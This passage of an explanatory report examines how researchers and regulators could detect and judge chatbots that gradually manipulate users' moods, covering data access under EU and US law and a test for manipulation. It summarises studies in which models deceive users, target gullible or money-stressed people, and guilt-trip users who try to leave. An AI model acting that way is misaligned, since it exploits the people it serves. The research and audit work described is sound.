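The files also lack important information. A history shows what the assistant wrote, but usually not its hidden instructions, how another version would have replied, or which company experiments the user was in. It also leaves out conversations the user deleted or had with other chatbots. OpenAI does not face the same recruitment problem, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone to export a file. Phang and colleagues surveyed users inside ChatGPT and linked the answers to internal user codes.

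The most useful data donation project would recruit people in advance, ask them to rate their mood outside the app for three months, and collect their chat histories at the end. Researchers could then check whether a person's mood fell before or after the replies became gloomier. A change of model on a known date would provide another test, but if everyone got the new model at once, a drop in mood might be due to the season or the news.

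### What European law can compel

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders the strongest legal route to a company's data. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Three of its articles matter most here:

- Article 34 requires the company to assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to users' mental wellbeing.
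- Article 37 requires an independent audit every year of whether the company is meeting its duties.
- Article 40 lets regulators and approved researchers obtain internal data.

The Digital Services Act's rules for very large search engines now cover ChatGPT, at least in part. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the designation on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, so as of early December researchers cannot yet rely on them.

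It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. If regulators reject that argument, evening conversations like Ana's could fall largely outside the assessment. An assistant without a search function might not qualify as a search engine, however many people use it.

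Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes a weakness of the annual audit in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, which is that companies choose their own auditors. The auditor also only has to check compliance with the law, not every way a system might affect people. A company that never measured users' moods over months could still pass if the auditor accepted its other evidence on mental wellbeing, though a good auditor would ask why that measurement was missing.

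For independent researchers, Article 40(4) is the more promising route. It lets vetted researchers request data to study the risks covered by Article 34, or to judge whether a company's countermeasures work. The Commission adopted detailed rules on these requests in July 2025, and they took effect that October. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, needs the data for the stated purpose and can keep it secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

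The rules' examples of data that researchers may request include the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of its product. These results are especially useful for studying slow manipulation because the company may have assigned users to versions at random. But Article 40 gives researchers access only to existing data, so they cannot order the company to run a new experiment or start asking users about their mood.

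AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from publishers, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers access to data that are publicly accessible on a service, but this helps little with private conversations.

Two other duties could support an audit. Large services must publish a record of their adverts, including how they were targeted. OpenAI lets advertisers describe the conversations where they want an advert to appear, and Olaizola Rosenblat argues that publishing these descriptions would show whether advertisers can ask to appear beside users discussing health symptoms or personal conflicts. Such a request would be direct evidence of an attempt to reach people when they are low, though not of its effect. Services must also offer a recommendation option that does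 not use profiling. In a chatbot, that might mean switching off memory, which would let auditors compare the chatbot's behaviour with and without it.

### Reporting duties elsewhere

California's SB 243 is narrower. It passed the State Assembly in September 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, and the governor signed it the following month. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. These reports will cover emergencies but not small declines in a user's mood. More duties may follow, since legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026), *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address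 Chatbot Safety for Children*.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launching such a service, after a major technical change, and when they reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The regulator reviews these assessments every year and can inspect a provider that has failed to carry one out.

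The assessment covers the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, complaints, and how the provider handles users in extreme distress. None of the listed items requires the provider to track ordinary users' moods over time. The rules apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, so they exclude work assistants and question-answering tools that don't offer it. Ana's assistant may or may not be covered, because it is a general tool that she confides in. The largest fine the rules themselves set is about $30,000, though regulators can also suspend a service.

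The Chinese rules could help data donation too, because they require providers to let users copy their chat records. Someone would still have to collect those records and measure the donors' mood.

US regulators have demanded information from chatbot companies even though the country has no general law on chatbots. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to describe how they test for and monitor harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they use what people tell the chatbots. The FTC can require answers in such a study even when it is not enforcing a particular law. A public report may be far off, since these studies often take years (DLA Piper, 2025).

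The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into possible consumer protection violations. In October 2026 it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Subpoenas can uncover an instruction to keep users talking or an unpublished internal study. Such documents would be strong evidence of what a company intended or knew, but they would show an effect on mood only if the company had measured one.

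### Why cause depends on random assignment

| Evidence | How replies differ | How users change | Whether replies changed mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Yes | No | No |
| Donated histories alone | Yes, among donors | Partly, from their writing | No |
| Donated histories with repeated mood ratings | Yes, among donors | Yes, among donors | Only suggestive |
| Company records without random assignment | Yes | If the company measured it | Only suggestive |
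| Company experiment with mood ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the feature tested |

If the matched simulated accounts show that the assistant is gloomier with people who are already low, that alone could explain a link between gloomy replies and low moods in donated histories. Knowing which came first helps, but the assistant may respond to signs of decline in a person's messages before their mood ratings fall, so gloomy replies could come first without causing the drop.

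Random assignment removes this problem because users' moods do not determine which version they get. Outsiders can sometimes assign users themselves. They can pay some volunteers to stop using an assistant, as Zhao and colleagues did, or ask a random half to switch off its memory. They can also build their own chatbot, as Velez and colleagues did. But volunteers know when they have switched off a feature, and another chatbot may not share the suspected fault. Only the company can randomly assign users to versions of the real product with or without a hidden feature that they cannot switch off.

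Company records can also correct what users believe about a system. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) followed a companion agent called Lita for a month in a small office, and compared records of what its software had done with what the agent said about itself and what its users believed. Such records are useful because tests of behaviour cover only what an agent displays. If Ana's assistant tells her that it ignores her past moods, an auditor should check the claim against records of what its software did.

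### A combined audit

An outside team could use all three routes in this order:

1. Collect donated histories and look for a specific pattern, such as the assistant mentioning old setbacks more often than recoveries.
2. Publish a prediction about that pattern, then test it with matched accounts on the real product, using new conversations.
3. Recruit several thousand users to rate their mood outside the app for three months and agree to share their histories.
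4. Ask the company, through Article 40 where it applies, which versions it assigned at random and what the results were.
5. With the volunteers' consent, ask the company which version each of them received, and compare their moods by version.

The last step combines the company's random assignment with a measure of mood that the company does not control. This step needs as many people as the company's own experiment would, roughly 3,200 to 6,300 on each version to detect a shift of 0.05 SD. Volunteers must join before the versions diverge, so that the comparison includes anyone who later quits.

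If the company has no suitable experiment or refuses to share the assignments, the team can still report how the assistant's replies differ and whether its users' moods fell. It can also ask the regulator to press for a trial that removes the suspected feature for a random group of users.

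## Deciding whether a shift is manipulation

Suppose a company stops its assistant from bringing up old setbacks for a random half of its users, and their mood improves by 0.05 SD. The company now knows that the habit lowers mood. To decide whether the habit is manipulation, an investigator can ask five questions in this order:

1. What in the system causes the shift?
2. Does the shift serve someone other than the user?
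3. Is the influence hidden, or does it exploit a weakness?
4. Does it harm the user?
5. Would the user endorse it once told?

If manipulation is influence that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness, the question about hiding and weakness determines whether a shift is manipulation. The other questions support that judgement. An investigator can't judge the influence without knowing what caused the shift, and knowing who benefits helps to explain why the behaviour exists. The amount of harm determines how urgent it is to stop the behaviour, and the user's own opinion is a check on the investigator's.

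In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model play an airline's assistant. A customer who said money was extremely tight asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When hidden instructions told it to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. This is a clear case of manipulation because the advice serves the airline, the customer cannot see the instructions, and the model uses a weakness the customer disclosed against them.

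### A therapy app and a flattering assistant

The therapy app that improved the mental health of women in Mexico was clearly not manipulative. The women knew what it was for and felt better, and most would presumably approve of how it worked. The app's maker may earn money from it, but that doesn't make it manipulative, just as charging for treatment doesn't make a dentist manipulative. Users don't need to know the purpose of every exercise if they have agreed to the aim and the general method. If the app used what a woman had confided to sell her a more expensive plan, that would be manipulation even if her mood kept improving.

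The flattering version of Ana's assistant is harder to judge. Flattery can serve the company by earning it better ratings, and it exploits people's wish to be right. Ana can see the praise, but she can't see that the assistant would have praised almost anyone. The harm is uncertain. The three-week sycophancy trial found a small drop in people's satisfaction with their social lives, but no other trial has confirmed this yet.

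Whether the shift is manipulation depends largely on what Ana wants from the assistant. If she asks whether she treated her sister fairly, and the assistant would have said yes whatever she had done, it has misled her about something she wanted to know. If she asks only for comfort, she might learn how the assistant works and still want it to continue.

### Companions that make leaving feel bad

Researchers have measured both how often manipulation occurs on companion apps and what effect it has. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o exchange four messages with an app's chatbot and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was manipulative. The replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai, 13.5%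 on Chai and 0% on the wellbeing app Flourish. The paper's reported average of 37% excludes Flourish.

They then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one taken from the apps. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange of this kind and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

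| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average extra time in the chat | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
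| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic the researchers tested kept people talking longer than an ordinary farewell did, but not because people were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting at something unsaid raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but did not change enjoyment. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative farewell. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

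These farewells meet the definition of manipulation. They make users stay longer, which can earn the company money, and they exploit curiosity or politeness. People who repeat that they want to leave are hardly endorsing them. The harm is less certain, because the average delay was under a minute and a half and nobody measured users' mood the next day. Brief guilt would mostly fade by morning. A user who feels guilty every evening might become more attached to the companion, but the experiments were too short to test this.

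Hinting at something unsaid kept people in the conversation longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to quit. A company that waits for complaints or cancellations would therefore probably miss the most effective tactic.

The audit doesn't show whether the companies planned these replies, training produced them, or someone wrote a clingy character. Advertising alone doesn't explain the rates, since Chai carried adverts and Replika did not.

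### How manipulation can arise without a plan

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training alone can produce manipulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but in one version of the experiment 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to do it.

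The model learned to encourage the 2% of users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It recognised them from background descriptions that portrayed them as gullible or dependent, and it could still do so when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Even such a small group matters because the model earns more approval by treating it differently. If each of 100 users rewards only the kind of reply they like, giving everyone sensible advice earns 98 thumbs up, while encouraging the two and giving the rest sensible advice earns 100.

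Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in another it made the manipulation subtler. A booking assistant had learned to lie when a booking failed. With the filter, instead of lying, it tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather.

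Williams and colleagues designed some of the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiment cannot show how often real users would reward it. The conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, because training became unstable when the researchers tried longer ones. Thumbs-up ratings later contributed to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but nothing suggests that the update targeted a few susceptible users.

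Jiang and colleagues found targeting in later models without training them to do it. For each of 540 everyday choices, they recorded which option a model recommended, then gave the model hidden instructions that named the other option as the business's goal. Each customer message had two versions, for example one saying money was extremely tight and one saying it was not an issue. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the business's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money worries to do so, even when the instructions named only the goal.

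Across nine open models, the hidden goal increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage. The increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for customers short of money than for those with enough, and 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. For the newest Gemini model in the study, these gaps were about 20 points. But GPT-6.1-sol pushed the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so this behaviour is avoidable.

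Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell exploitative sales pushes from ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, the classifiers were right 79% of the time when given only the model's reply and 83% when also given the customer's message. They still worked when the model was instructed to hide its goal, but in those cases they were little better than chance at telling whether a business had set the goal or the model had pushed the option by itself. Training on examples of hidden goals made them considerably better at this.

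An outside auditor may therefore find exploitation without knowing who caused it. These were also single replies, each with a specific option to promote, whereas the gloom in Ana's case developed slowly.

### Rewarding a system for preferences it can change

Instead of finding susceptible users, a system can score well by making users easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total after n conspiracy theories is

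−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

From the third one onwards, changing Bob scores higher than respecting his original wishes. A reward based on what he likes at the time is enough to produce this result, even if the system has no separate goal of changing him. Similarly, if Ana's assistant made her need more reassurance, she might rate its reassurance more highly.

Rewarding a system according to the user's original wishes would protect Bob but could harm others. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage a client's existing unhealthy habits of thought. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

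This also complicates the question of whether a user would endorse an influence. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily, but it soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up eating badly. She would have been horrified by this beforehand, but if an investigator asked her afterwards, she would approve of the result and defend the assistant. Someone with depression might do the reverse, resisting treatment at first and being grateful for it once the depression has lifted.

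The investigator should therefore ask at both times if possible, and also describe the influence to similar people who have not experienced it. If the answers differ, how the change came about is a better guide. If Alice had changed her mind after reading evidence about diet, she could recheck that evidence, but being soothed gave her nothing to check.

Users also need to be told specifically what the system does. In interviews for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, one person who had used an early version of the warning labels recalled feeling that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The labels gave that person a name for what the chatbot was doing.

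### Trying and succeeding

The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often a model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. To count attempts, another language model checked each reply in the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- turning the user against other people;
- making users doubt their surroundings;
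- making users doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency.

The researchers measured success by whether people's beliefs moved towards the model's goal, and whether they would sign a petition or give up part of their payment.

Telling the model to use manipulative cues more than tripled how often it tried them. This did not make it significantly more successful on any outcome in the policy conversations, and in the finance conversations it did better on only one outcome out of four. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while turning people against others was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting.

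The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of their effect on users, and a small effect does not show that there were no attempts. Even at the lower rate of attempts, 8.8% of replies, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue if cues occurred independently.

The eight cues would miss much of what Ana's assistant does. It can give a gloomy reading of her manager's message without appealing to fear, although repeated hints that her colleagues dislike her might count as making her doubt her surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues did not test companionship or mental health, and their results differed between India and the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so their findings may not apply to Ana.

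Little evidence exists on repeated attempts at manipulation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that the effects of manipulative wording on behaviour were still present a week later, and that people with repeated exposure recovered less. The link between repeated exposure and weaker recovery is an association, but it is a reason to test whether the effects build up.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

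Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's ability to reason. On this definition, Ana's assistant is manipulative only if someone, or perhaps the model itself, is acting deliberately. Requiring intent has the advantage of separating manipulation from accidental influences such as a week of rain, which also lowers people's moods.

A model's intent is hard to establish. Williams and colleagues had the models they trained write out their reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it showed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. This might be evidence of an intention to manipulate, but a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reaches an answer, and here training seemed to have distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned a reward.

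The alternative is to look at the behaviour's function. Thorns function to deter animals because plants with thorns survived better, although no plant planned them. Likewise, the model encourages the susceptible 2% because doing so won their approval. If a quirk in the training data made a model gloomy, regardless of users' reactions, the gloom would be a harmful side effect rather than manipulation. A company could test this by retraining the model without the reward that depends on users' reactions. If the behaviour disappeared, it probably existed because of its effect on users.

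A test based on function alone would count too many things as manipulation. Popular songs also survive because of how they affect listeners, so the influence must also be hidden or exploit a weakness. The philosopher Michael Klenk has proposed a different test, in which manipulators are careless about whether their influence gives people good reasons. A company that trains its AI on thumbs-up ratings without asking why users give them could fit this description even if it wishes its users well. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which concerns robots, similarly traces some manipulation to design goals such as maximising engagement. A company can choose such a goal without choosing any particular tactic for achieving it.

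A behaviour's function is enough to decide whether to stop it, because Ana is no better off if nobody planned her gloom. Intention matters more for blame and punishment. A company that did not foresee an effect may be less culpable at first, but it can no longer call the effect unplanned if it learns of it and keeps the feature because usage is up.

### What European law prohibits

The EU's AI Act does not require a human intention to manipulate. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if four conditions all hold:

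- someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

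The ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate because manipulation received good human feedback during training. It does not cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against likely significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A small, cumulative shift in mood would rarely meet all four conditions, first because a low mood is not itself a decision. In the Commission's example, background sounds or images make users anxious, but the anxiety counts only because it changes their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. An investigator would have to link Ana's low mood to something she did, such as paying for a subscription or dropping a friend.

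The other obstacle is the size of the harm. Harm that builds up gradually can still count, because recital 29 in the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. But an average fall of 0.05 SD is unlikely to count as significant harm to any one person. Article 5(1)(a) also covers harm to groups, so a lawyer could argue that a small harm to a million people is significant. However, the Commission says the prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly. A fall of 0.5 SD in a susceptible 2% of people would make a stronger case, especially if it changed what they did.

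Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a hidden technique. A bad few months at work would probably not count as such a vulnerability. This ban mentions harm only to individuals, so adding up small harms across many users would be harder to justify.

Regulators' examples are mostly much more serious. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, lists chatbots that promote self-harm and toys that encourage children to attempt dangerous challenges. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* summarises examples unlikely to cause significant harm, including music recommendations that avoid depressing songs and companions that are engaging without being manipulative. A companion that makes users feel guilty for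 saying goodbye would not fit that last description, but delaying them by a minute is hardly significant harm.

The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of the large-scale risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the AI Act, defines manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes. They argue that tests before release should also count attempts to manipulate, and that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. Because the code is concerned with large populations, it suits small effects better than Article 5 does. But it covers distorted beliefs and behaviour, so a shift in mood alone might fall outside it.

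The EU's July 2026 amendment to the AI Act left both bans on manipulation unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

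Consumer and data protection law still apply to practices that Article 5 does not cover. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, so it may be better suited to a companion that uses guilt to sell subscriptions. But it concerns people's decisions as consumers, so it would not help Ana if the assistant had only made her gloomier.
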